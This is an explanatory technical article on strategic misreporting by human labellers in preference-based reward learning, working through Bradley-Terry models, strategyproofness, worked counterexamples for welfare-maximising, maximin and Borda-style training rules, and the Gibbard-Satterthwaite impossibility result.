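# Strategic misreporting by labellers in preference-based reward learning, and bounds on what it gains them

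## Learning a reward from several people's comparisons, and what counts as a gain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. For a chatbot, these judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the one she prefers. An algorithm fits a reward model to many such comparisons. The reward model gives any answer a numerical score, and further training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that this procedure produced several of ChatGPT's behaviours, including admitting mistakes and rejecting inappropriate requests.

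Labellers, the people who compare the answers, disagree with each other, and some may care how the finished system behaves. A labeller who cares can sometimes gain by marking the answer she likes less as the better one, if that moves the system closer to what she wants. This is called strategic misreporting, and it belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that give self-interested people a reason to tell the truth.

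Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave an early reason to expect strategic misreporting in RLHF. They proved that when labellers have different tastes, ordinary reward learning implicitly combines their labels by Borda count, which scores each option by the number of rivals that voters rank below it. They pointed out that this gives labellers an incentive to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists more kinds of labellers who might misreport, including inattentive and ideologically motivated ones. These are arguments about incentives, and none of the three papers reports how many labellers were found to misreport.

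Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, formalised the worry about strategic misreporting. In their model, *k* labellers each receive *n* pairs of answers and mark one answer in each pair. A labeller cannot choose which pairs she sees, so she can influence the outcome only through her marks.

### Rewards and noisy choices

Each answer enters the problem as a list of *d* numbers, its features. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues explain, the features usually come from a pre-trained model with its last layer removed. A labeller's tastes are a second list of *d* numbers, her reward parameter $\theta$, with one weight per feature. Her reward for answer *a* to prompt *s* is the weighted sum

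$$r_\theta(s,a) = \langle \theta, \phi(s,a) \rangle,$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the answer's feature vector and the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". This is the linear reward assumption. The theory also caps the length of $\theta$ at a constant *B* and the length of any feature vector at a constant *L*, so every reward lies between −*BL* and *BL*.

In an invented example with *d* = 2, the features measure how direct and how cautious an answer is. Answer A has features (0.6, 0.2) and answer B has (0.3, 0.6). A labeller with $\theta$ = (2, −1) likes directness and dislikes caution. Her reward for A is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1, and for B it is 2 × 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.

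The linearity assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the features themselves can be complex. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make the same assumption and note that a richer set of features can capture preferences that are non-linear in an answer's raw attributes. They also concede that if the features omit something people care about, or if training changes the features, the guarantees hold only for an approximation of the real system. Zhu and colleagues say that InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, did adjust its features during reward training, but they hold the features fixed in their analysis for simplicity.

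People do not mark the better answer every time. The standard description of their inconsistency is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, under which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P_\theta(a_0 \text{ preferred to } a_1) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(s,a_0)}}{e^{r_\theta(s,a_0)} + e^{r_\theta(s,a_1)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(s,a_0) - r_\theta(s,a_1)\big).$$

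Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. In the example the difference is 1, so the labeller marks A with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, and B with probability about 27%. If she valued the two answers equally, the difference would be 0 and she would mark each with probability $\sigma(0) = 1/2$.

Since only the difference counts, adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. The length of $\theta$ does matter. A labeller with $\theta$ = (4, −2) ranks every pair of answers exactly as the first labeller does, but she marks A 88% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, labellers with stronger preferences choose more consistently, and much of what follows depends on this.

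The learning algorithm sees the marks and has to work back to $\theta$. The usual tool, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues set out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is the maximum likelihood estimate, the reward parameter under which the observed labels are most probable. For labeller *i*, with labels $o^{i,1}, \dots, o^{i,n}$, it is

$$\hat\theta_i = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(o^{i,j}).$$

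If a labeller compared A with B a hundred times and marked A in 73 of them, the estimated reward difference would be the logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.99, close to the true value of 1. In real data, the comparisons cover many pairs, and the algorithm looks for the vector that best fits them all. Because *n* is finite, the estimate has some error. Kleine Buening and colleagues compute a separate estimate for each labeller, which requires a record of who gave which label. Developers commonly pool everyone's labels and fit a single reward model.

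### Utility, welfare and suboptimality

A policy is a rule for answering: given a prompt, it produces an answer, or a probability for each possible answer. RLHF ends by choosing a policy, and a strategic labeller cares about that policy. Her utility from it is the average reward she would assign to its answers, over prompts from some fixed distribution $\rho$:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\langle \theta_i^*, \phi(s,\pi(s))\rangle\big] = \langle \theta_i^*, z_\pi\rangle, \qquad z_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\phi(s,\pi(s))].$$

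The star marks her true parameter. The second form follows from linearity, so a policy affects her only through its average features $z_\pi$. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the definition to interactions of several steps by adding up the rewards from each step, but the case of one prompt and one answer already contains all the essential elements.

Social welfare is the average of the labellers' true utilities,

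$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi),$$

and the suboptimality of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is the welfare it leaves on the table, $W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest welfare. Add to the example a second labeller with $\theta$ = (−1, 3), who wants caution. Her reward is 0 for A and 1.5 for B. If there is only one prompt, always answering A gives a welfare of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and always answering B gives (0 + 1.5)/2 = 0.75. B is the best policy, and a system that always answers A has a suboptimality of 0.25.

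Averaging utilities assumes that a unit of reward counts the same for every person. Wojtowicz and colleagues defend weighted sums of utilities with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives that form from a few conditions on rational social choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues weight everyone equally and assume that the labellers represent the population the system will serve. Even with equal weights, a labeller whose true parameter vector is ten times as long as another's moves the average ten times as far, and that length can be inferred only from how consistently she labels.

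### Misreport, gain and strategyproofness

An honest labeller in this theory draws each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities at her true parameter $\theta_i^*$. A labeller who misreports picks some other parameter $\tilde\theta_i$ and draws all her labels from the probabilities at that one. The pairs she judges stay the same. Write $D_i^*$ for her honest data, $\tilde D_i$ for her false data, $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's data and $\hat\pi(\cdot)$ for the policy that the training rule produces. Her gain from misreporting is then

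$$\text{gain}_i = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\theta_i}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta_i^*}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big].$$

Both terms use her true utility $J_i$ and average over the randomness in her own labels. A lie that does worse than the truth on average therefore doesn't count as a gain, even if it does better on a lucky draw.

Suppose the training rule picks the policy with the highest average estimated reward, and *n* is so large that the estimates are practically exact. With honest labels, the two people in the example get answer B. Now suppose the first labeller draws her marks from (4, −2) instead of (2, −1), which overstates one preference but reverses none. Her apparent reward for A rises to 2. This raises the apparent welfare of A to (2 + 0)/2 = 1, above B's 0.75, so the system answers A. Her true utility goes from 0 to 1, so her gain is 1.

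A training rule is strategyproof if the gain is never positive, for any labeller, any false parameter and any data from the others. It is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if the gain never exceeds $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{gain}_i \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i,\ \text{all } \tilde\theta_i \neq \theta_i^*\ \text{and all } D_{-i}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero recovers strategyproofness. This standard is demanding because it must hold for all $D_{-i}$, including cases in which the other labellers lie or label at random. A labeller therefore need not guess what the others will do before deciding to be honest. Game theorists call truth-telling a dominant strategy in this case. A weaker standard would require only that honesty be a labeller's best reply when everyone else is honest.

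A rule that ignores the labels and always returns the same policy is strategyproof but useless, so strategyproofness does not guarantee a good policy. Utilities lie between −*BL* and *BL*, so no labeller can gain more than 2*BL* by misreporting, and every rule is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof when $\varepsilon$ is at least 2*BL*. A bound on the gain is therefore informative only to the extent that it is below 2*BL*.

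What counts as a gain depends on what the labeller wants. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), workers seek long-term influence or payment, and a mechanism is truthful if honesty earns them more of what they seek. Such workers might not care what the finished model does. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that people who label strategically care about outcomes, and that influence over an estimate is only a means to those outcomes. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) also assume that participants care about the trained model, but they have groups report whole reward models instead of labels. In their experiments, which included fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with one reward model for harmlessness and another for humour, groups could benefit by distorting their reports, and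 their remedy was to charge the groups payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues want a rule that works without money, since payments are often impractical.

### Choosing a parameter before the labels exist

In practice, a dishonest labeller could label honestly at first, then reverse the few of her *n* labels that matter most to her. Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately exclude this by using an *ex ante* definition, in which the labeller chooses a parameter beforehand and her labels are then drawn at random according to it.

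The reason for comparing one parameter with another is that labels are noisy. At a reward difference of 1, an honest labeller marks the worse answer as better 27% of the time. If she could revise her marks, she might correct those mistakes, and it would be hard to tell whether she was manipulating the system or just fixing errors. Comparing parameters avoids this problem because both reports then contain the same kind of noise.

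The formal definition of a misreport covers only some of the ways a labeller can lie. A labeller with *n* pairs can submit any of $2^n$ patterns of marks, but the definition only lets her choose *d* numbers, after which her marks are drawn independently at random. Someone who labels honestly about medicine and dishonestly about politics falls outside the definition unless the features separate the two subjects. So does someone who lies only when the two answers are nearly tied. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies a kind of lying that the definition excludes, in which an adversary sees each clean label before deciding whether to flip it, up to a fixed budget of flips. Whether a bound on the *ex ante* gain also covers a labeller who edits her marks in this way depends on how the bound is proved.

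The definition also counts a labeller as misreporting if she marks the answer she prefers every time. Bradley-Terry labels drawn from a finite parameter always contain some noise, which disappears only as the parameter is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The table gives the chance of marking the better answer when a labeller draws from her true parameter and from scaled-up versions of it.

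| True reward difference | True parameter | Parameter × 2 | Parameter × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Wojtowicz and colleagues derive the limit of this scaling, in which choices become deterministic and only the sign of each reward difference matters. The same limit arises in estimation. If a labeller marks A all 100 times it is compared with B, the logarithm of 100/0 has no finite value, and the estimated difference grows without bound unless the algorithm caps it. Labels without noise therefore look like labels from someone who has the same tastes but feels extremely strongly about them, and they count as exaggeration under the definition.

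In the model, a single parameter sets both how much the labeller cares and how often she makes mistakes. No value of it describes a person who has mild preferences but rarely makes mistakes, and her sincere labels make her preferences look stronger than they are. "Truthful" is therefore a technical term in these theorems, and some sincere people would not meet its definition.

How much this matters depends on the training rule. Under the averaging rule in the example, the manipulation consisted entirely of exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that count only which side each participant takes on each question, so overstating a preference achieves nothing. They can also state the property more simply because their participants report parameters directly (their *k* is *d* here, and their *N* is *k* here). Without labels, there is no noise and no need to specify when the lie happens.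 However, they do not account for estimation error, which depends on *n*.

### Gain, harm and sabotage

In the two-person example the misreport brought the first labeller a gain of 1 and cost the second 1.5. Welfare, the average, fell by 0.25. In general, when labeller *i* misreports,

$$\text{change in } W = \frac{1}{k}\Big(\text{gain}_i + \sum_{j\neq i} \text{change in } J_j\Big).$$

$\varepsilon$-strategyproofness limits the first term in the bracket but not the second, which economists would call an externality, an effect of one person's choice on others. The second term can even be positive. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under their proposed median-based rule, a labeller who exaggerates without reversing any preference never makes the group's outcome worse and sometimes improves it.

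Neither quantity describes an attacker who wants damage for its own sake. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let such an attacker inspect the dataset and rewrite up to a share $\varepsilon$ of it, including both features and labels, and judge a defence by the suboptimality of the resulting policy. (Their $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the data; in $\varepsilon$-strategyproofness it is an amount of utility.) A designer can deter strategic labellers by ensuring that they gain nothing from lying, but this does not deter a saboteur, so the designer has to build a system that tolerates bad data.

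A small gain to a labeller who misreports does not imply small harm to the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeller's misreport gains her almost nothing but destroys nearly all the attainable welfare. An $\varepsilon$-strategyproof rule protects the group from her only if she would not lie for a gain of $\varepsilon$ or less, and no theorem in this literature establishes that people behave this way.

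## How one labeller can profit by misreporting

Suppose every labeller compares an unlimited number of pairs, and the pairs vary enough to reveal how she weighs each feature. The maximum likelihood estimate then equals the parameter she used to generate her labels, even if it isn't her true one. Each labeller in effect reports a list of *d* numbers to the training rule, so we only need to ask whether she gains by reporting a false list. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this simplification to show that a labeller can manipulate two published training rules.

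### Maximising average welfare

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) proposed the first rule in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. They record who gave each label, estimate a reward parameter for each labeller (their *M* is *k* here), and draw a confidence set around each estimate. They then score every policy under the least favourable parameters in those sets and choose the one that scores best. This caution matters when data are scarce. With unlimited data, each confidence set shrinks to a point, and the version that Kleine Buening and colleagues call Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises the average reported reward.

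The two features are again directness and caution. Labeller 1 has parameter (1, 0) and cares only about directness, while labeller 2 has (0, 1) and cares only about caution. For every prompt, the system can give answer *a*, with features (1/2, 1/2), or answer *b*, with features (3/4, 0).

| | Answer *a* | Answer *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, true parameter (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeller 1, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
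| Labeller 2, true parameter (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Average if labeller 1 misreports | 1/4 | 3/8 |

With honest labels, the rule picks *a*, and labeller 1 gets 1/2. If she reports (1, −1), she claims to dislike caution, although she is indifferent to it. Her apparent reward for *b* stays at 1 × 3/4 − 1 × 0 = 3/4, but her apparent reward for *a* drops to 1 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/2 = 0. The rule now picks *b*, which is worth 3/4 to her, so she gains 1/4. Labeller 2 loses 1/2, and average welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

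Misreporting changes her labels only modestly. Under Bradley-Terry, labeller 1's true reward difference of 1/4 means that she picks *b* over *a* in 56% of comparisons if she is honest. When she misreports, her reported reward difference is 3/4 and she picks *b* 68% of the time. Someone whose true parameter was (1, −1) would produce labels with exactly the same probabilities, so no statistical test on the labels could show that she misreported.

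Zhong and colleagues' main proposal maximises Nash welfare, which multiplies the labellers' utilities instead of adding them, after adding a constant *C* to every reward to keep the utilities positive. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not work through this version, but the same misreport works here too. With honest labels the product is $(C+\tfrac12)^2 = C^2 + C + \tfrac14$ for *a* and $(C+\tfrac34)C = C^2 + \tfrac34 C$ for *b*, so *a* wins. After the misreport the product for *a* falls to $C(C+\tfrac12) = C^2 + \tfrac12 C$, and *b* wins. In the current version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that such rules need not be strategyproof and state that their guarantees assume non-strategic feedback.

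### Protecting the worst-off labeller

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to stop majority preferences from overriding minority ones. In one of its experiments, most of the simulated labellers wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and a minority wanted concise ones. A model trained on a single reward produced positive text and ignored conciseness. The proposed method infers groups of like-minded labellers from the data, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy to maximise the utility of the worst-off group. A penalty keeps the policy close to the initial model.

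Kleine Buening and colleagues drop the penalty and treat each labeller as her own group. Their counterexample therefore applies more directly to the maximin principle than to the full algorithm, in which a dishonest labeller might share her group's reward model with many honest people. The two answers and labeller 1 are unchanged, but labeller 2 now has parameter (1/2, 1/2).

| | Answer *a* | Answer *b* |
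|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, true parameter (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeller 1, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Labeller 2, true parameter (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Minimum if both are honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Minimum if labeller 1 misreports | 0 | 3/8 |

With honest labels, the rule picks *a*. If labeller 1 instead reports (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from *a*, so the rule picks *b*. She gains 1/4 and labeller 2 loses 1/8. Average welfare rises from 1/2 to 9/16, but the true minimum welfare, which the rule is supposed to maximise, falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Whether the lie did harm depends on whether the designer wanted to raise average or minimum welfare.

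The calculation assumes that the system must always give the same answer. If it can randomise, the rule gives *b* with probability 4/7, because at that mixture both labellers appear to get a utility of 3/7. Labeller 1's true utility is then 3/7 × 1/2 + 4/7 × 3/4 = 9/14, and her gain shrinks to 1/7.

She has a better lie, which the paper does not mention. She can report (1/2, 0), half her true strength. Her apparent rewards become 1/4 for *a* and 3/8 for *b*, which are also the minimums under each. The rule therefore picks *b* outright, even if it is allowed to randomise, and she gains the full 1/4. Exaggerating her taste for directness would achieve nothing, because the rule maximises the reward of whoever seems worst off. A labeller can thus profit under a maximin rule by marking more nearly at random, which looks like carelessness. Here, she prefers *b* to *a* in 53% of comparisons instead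 of 56%.

### A large claim about a feature nobody values

In both examples the liar's gain was comparable in size to the other labeller's loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues' Proposition 3.4 shows how lopsided the two can be under Pessimistic Social Welfare. There are *k* labellers and three features. Labeller 1 has parameter (0, 1, 0), and each of the others has $(\tfrac{B}{k-1}, 0, 0)$, where *B* is the cap on the length of a parameter. Nobody values the third feature. The answers have features

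$$\phi(a) = \big(\sqrt{L^2 - 2\varepsilon^2},\, 0,\, 0\big), \qquad \phi(b) = \big(0,\, \varepsilon,\, \sqrt{L^2-\varepsilon^2}\big),$$

where *L* is the cap on the length of a feature vector and $\varepsilon$ is as small as one likes. The squares of *b*'s entries add up to exactly $L^2$, so both answers respect the cap.

| | Answer *a* | Answer *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, true parameter (0, 1, 0) | 0 | $\varepsilon$ |
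| Labeller 1, reporting (0, 0, *B*) | 0 | $B\sqrt{L^2-\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Each of the *k* − 1 others | $\frac{B}{k-1}\sqrt{L^2-2\varepsilon^2}$ | 0 |
| Sum if all are honest | $B\sqrt{L^2-2\varepsilon^2}$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Sum if labeller 1 misreports | $B\sqrt{L^2-2\varepsilon^2}$ | $B\sqrt{L^2-\varepsilon^2}$ |

With honest labels, *a* wins easily. If labeller 1 claims to care only about the third feature, and as strongly as the cap allows, *b* wins narrowly, because $L^2 - \varepsilon^2$ is slightly larger than $L^2 - 2\varepsilon^2$. Her true gain is $\varepsilon$, and everyone else's utility drops to zero.

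Suppose *k* = 11, *B* = 10, *L* = 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1. Each of the ten other labellers has parameter (1, 0, 0) and gets a reward of about 0.99 from *a*, for a total of 9.90. Labeller 1's false report gives *b* an apparent reward of 9.95, so *b* wins. She gains 0.1, while the others lose 9.90 between them. Average welfare falls from 0.90 to 0.009, a loss of 99% of what the group could have had.

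According to the proposition, the suboptimality is close to *BL*, which would be 10 here, but the actual loss of average welfare is 0.89. The figures differ because the proof adds up the labellers' utilities, although the paper defines welfare as their average. Dividing by *k* reduces the suboptimality to about *BL*/*k*. In the abstract of the published version, Kleine Buening and colleagues write that a single strategic labeller can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare. After the correction, this claim still holds for the fraction of attainable welfare lost, since dividing both totals by *k* leaves their ratio unchanged, but it does not hold for the amount lost per person.

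A short argument that is not in the paper limits that amount for every misreport that benefits the liar under this rule. For *b* to overtake *a*, the liar's reported preference for *b* must be at least as strong as the others' combined preference for *a*. Her reported rewards lie between −*BL* and *BL*, so her reported preference is at most 2*BL*, and the others lose at most 2*BL* in total, however many of them there are. Since she gains, average welfare falls by less than 2*BL*/*k*, which is small when there are many labellers.

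The near-total loss in the proposition also requires the others to have weak preferences, because one labeller can overturn the group's choice only when a single report can outweigh the group's total stake. The others' parameters have length *B*/(*k* − 1), so their preferences together amount to what one person may claim. If the ten others in the numerical case had parameters of length 10, as the cap allows, their rewards for *a* would sum to 99, and labeller 1's claim of 9.95 would change nothing.

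### Pooled labels and the Borda count

The rules above need a record of who gave each label. Pooled training doesn't, because it fits one reward model to everybody's labels, but it can also reward lying. The Borda count result of Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, that labels are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

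The result follows from how maximum likelihood fits the scores. Write $\hat r(x)$ for the fitted score of answer *x*, and $p(x,y)$ for the share of labels that prefer *x* to *y*. At the best fit,

$$\sum_{y\neq x} \sigma\big(\hat r(x) - \hat r(y)\big) = \sum_{y \neq x} p(x,y) \quad \text{for every answer } x.$$

The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for *x* if it meets every rival once, and the right side is the number it actually averages. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins, and the two rankings agree. (If an answer wins every comparison, no finite score fits. A small penalty on large scores solves this without changing the ranking.)

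In this invented example of a profitable lie, there are four answers, P, Q, R and S, and three labellers who, when honest, always mark the answer they prefer. Labeller 1 ranks the answers P, Q, R, S. Labellers 2 and 3 rank them Q, P, R, S. An answer gets one Borda point from a labeller for each answer that labeller ranks below it. The table adds up each answer's points from labellers 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

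| Answer | Points if all are honest | Points if labeller 1 reports P, R, S, Q |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| Q | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 |
| R | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| S | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |

Q wins if all three labellers report honestly. Labeller 1 already ranks P first, so she cannot give it more points, but she can make it win by ranking Q below R and S, which takes two points from Q. This is safe for her because R and S are too far behind to win. It is no longer safe if labellers 2 and 3 also misreport, by ranking P last. Q and R then tie for first place with 6 points each, although all three labellers rank R third in their honest rankings.

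Misreports can also correct a bad result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell give an example in which 60% of people value one option at 10 and the rest value it at 0, for an average of 6. A second option averages 2.8 but has a higher Borda count than the first because it beats a third option 90% of the time. In a group of ten people with these preferences, two of the six who value the first option could falsely report that they prefer the third option to the second. The first option would then win by 12 Borda points to 11, and average utility would rise from 2.8 to 6.

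These manipulations rely on the system always giving its top-scoring answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a labeller can gain much less when the system samples its answers instead.

### Exaggerated and invented preferences

Under the average-welfare rule with two answers, a labeller's report matters only through the difference between her reported rewards,

$$\langle \tilde\theta_1, \phi(b) - \phi(a)\rangle.$$

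The labeller can increase this reward difference by exaggerating, which means reporting a longer parameter vector with the same direction. She can also invent a preference about a feature on which the answers differ but to which she is indifferent. In the first example, the difference in features is (1/4, −1/2). Reporting (3, 0), which triples her true parameter, and reporting (1, −1), which invents a preference about the second feature, both give a reward difference of 3/4. The two lies are interchangeable there except for the lengths of the reported vectors, which are 3 and $\sqrt 2$ (about 1.4) respectively.

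A cap on the length of the parameter therefore restrains exaggeration much more than invention. If *B* were 1, labeller 1's honest report would already be as long as the rule allows, so she could not exaggerate at all. She could still report roughly (0.45, −0.89), which has length 1 and gives a difference of 0.56, enough to outweigh labeller 2's preference of 0.5 for *a*. In the eleven-person case, only the invented preference works, because the strongest exaggeration, (0, 10, 0), adds just 1 to *b*'s total and she needs 9.90.

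Inventing a preference doesn't directly hurt labeller 1, because she doesn't care how the system scores on that feature, but she can lose by exaggerating it too much. Add to the first example an answer *c* with features (0, −1/4), which is not at all direct and slightly reckless. If she reports (1, −5), the reported rewards sum to 3/4 for *b* and 5/4 − 1/4 = 1 for *c*. The rule picks *c*, and her true utility drops to 0, which is 1/2 less than if she had reported honestly. To gain from lying, she needs some idea of what the other labellers want and which answers the system could give.

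Pooled training limits exaggeration differently. No labeller can prefer an answer more than 100% of the time, so labellers who already mark the answer they prefer in every comparison cannot exaggerate further. Labeller 1 in the Borda example was in this position, and she profited instead by falsely reporting that she preferred R and S to Q, in comparisons that could not make R or S win.

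## Why removing every gain costs welfare

Every rule in the last section rewards some lie. Some rules are strategyproof, meaning they never reward lying, such as the rule of always obeying one particular labeller. But Kleine Buening and colleagues use a 1970s result about elections to argue that every strategyproof rule can serve the group very badly.

### Two theorems about elections

A voting rule takes each voter's ranking of the candidates and returns a winner. Allan Gibbard, in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that if a voting rule is strategyproof and at least three candidates can win, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter gets her favourite among the candidates who can win, whatever the others want.

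The exceptions are strategyproof for simple reasons. A dictator gets what she wants by telling the truth, and nobody else's ballot affects the result. If only two candidates can win, majority voting is strategyproof because a voter can't gain by voting for the candidate she likes less. With three possible winners, she may want to rank a strong rival to her favourite below candidates she likes even less, as labeller 1 did to Q in the Borda example.

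The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves out rules that use chance, which Gibbard covered in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). He called a scheme unilateral if only one voter can affect the outcome, and duple if only two fixed candidates can win. He proved that every strategyproof scheme is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple schemes, as if the organiser picked one such scheme at random before opening the ballots. *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem*, a 2013 blog post, gives examples that include electing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter and holding a majority vote between two randomly drawn candidates. In 1978 Gibbard extended the analysis to procedures in which people submit something other than a ranking.

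### From voters to labellers

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.5) that any strategyproof learning rule has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*. They do this by showing that a strategyproof learner could be used to run a strategyproof election.

Start with an election with *k* voters and *m* candidates. Turn each voter into a labeller and each candidate into an answer to a single prompt. There are *d* = *m* features, and each answer has a 1 for its own feature and a 0 for every other. The entries of $\theta$ are then simply the labeller's rewards for the answers. Her favourite gets 1, her second choice gets $1-\delta$, and her *j*-th choice gets $\delta(m-j)$ for *j* > 2, where $\delta$ is a tiny positive number. (A list dash in front of the second weight can make it look like $-1-\delta$. That would put the second choice below the last, which gets 0, so $1-\delta$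 must be right.)

The election works by converting each ranking into a reward parameter, running the learner, and choosing the candidate whose answer the learner gives. If a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, the matching labeller could gain by drawing her labels from that ranking's parameter. A strategyproof learner rules this out, so the election is strategyproof too. If the learner doesn't randomise, the election must have a dictator or at most two possible winners.

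In an example of the dictator case with *k* = 4, four answers and $\delta$ = 0.01, labeller 1 ranks the answers $a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4$, and the other three labellers rank them $a_2, a_3, a_4, a_1$.

| Answer | Labeller 1 | Each of the other three | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $a_2$ | 0.99 | 1 | 0.9975 |
| $a_3$ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.745 |
| $a_4$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0075 |

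If labeller 1 is the dictator, the system answers $a_1$. Its suboptimality is 0.9975 − 0.25 = 0.7475, and it achieves 25.06% of the best possible welfare. As $\delta$ shrinks, these figures approach 3/4 and 1/4. For any *k*, the rewards for $a_1$ add up to 1 and those for $a_2$ to $k-\delta$, so the suboptimality is

$$\frac{k-\delta}{k} - \frac{1}{k} = \frac{k-1-\delta}{k} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{k-1}{k},$$

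and the welfare ratio approaches 1/*k*, which is the paper's Corollary 3.6.

The two-winner case is even worse. Suppose the system can only ever answer $a_3$ or $a_4$, and all four labellers rank the answers $a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4$. Welfare is then at most 0.01, while $a_1$ would give 1. This step needs at least four answers, because with three, any pair includes somebody's first or second choice. The proof states the condition as *k* ≥ 4, apparently a slip for *m* ≥ 4. The argument works with as few as two labellers.

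As in Proposition 3.4, the proof adds up utilities instead of averaging them, but the error is harmless here. The proof divides the loss by the best achievable total, and since the best average is close to 1, the result has the same limit as the loss of average welfare. The bound depends on the scale of the rewards. These parameters have length about $\sqrt2$, so the cap *B* must be at least that large when feature vectors have length 1. With general caps *B* and *L*, the same construction gives a loss of about $\frac{BL}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$, while the ratio stays at 1/*k*.

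Both results describe the worst case. If the labellers all agree, a dictatorship loses nothing.

### Learners that randomise

A system can give different answers with different probabilities. Even a deterministic learner is unpredictable to a labeller when *n* is finite, because her labels are noisy. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add a second argument, based on Gibbard's result for lotteries.

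Suppose each of the four labellers has a private favourite that the others care little about, and all four rank answer *b* second. Answer *b* gives a welfare of 0.99, while each private favourite gives about 1/4. A dictator never chooses *b*, because it is her second choice. A duple scheme might choose it, but the proof includes a large number *K* of answers that could be the shared second choice. Since each duple scheme has only two possible winners, the duple schemes in the mixture must give at least one of these answers a probability of 2/*K* or less. If that answer is everyone's second choice, the system almost never chooses it, and welfare is about 1/4.

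This argument wrongly treats every unilateral scheme as a dictatorship. Gibbard derives dictatorships only for schemes that guarantee Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning that no other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. As *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* points out, choosing at random among one fixed voter's top few candidates is also strategyproof. A system that tosses a coin between labeller 1's top two answers would choose *b* half the time, giving a welfare of about 0.62. We can repair the example by giving each labeller two private favourites and putting *b* third, with all three worth nearly 1 to her. The coin toss then never chooses *b*, and welfare falls back to about 1/4. Adding more private favourites extends the repair to systems that draw from more ranks.

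A second gap is harder to close. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, describes Gibbard's theorem as a result about schemes that are strategyproof for all utility functions. The election built from the learner is strategyproof only for voters whose rewards follow the pattern 1, $1-\delta$ and then values near zero.

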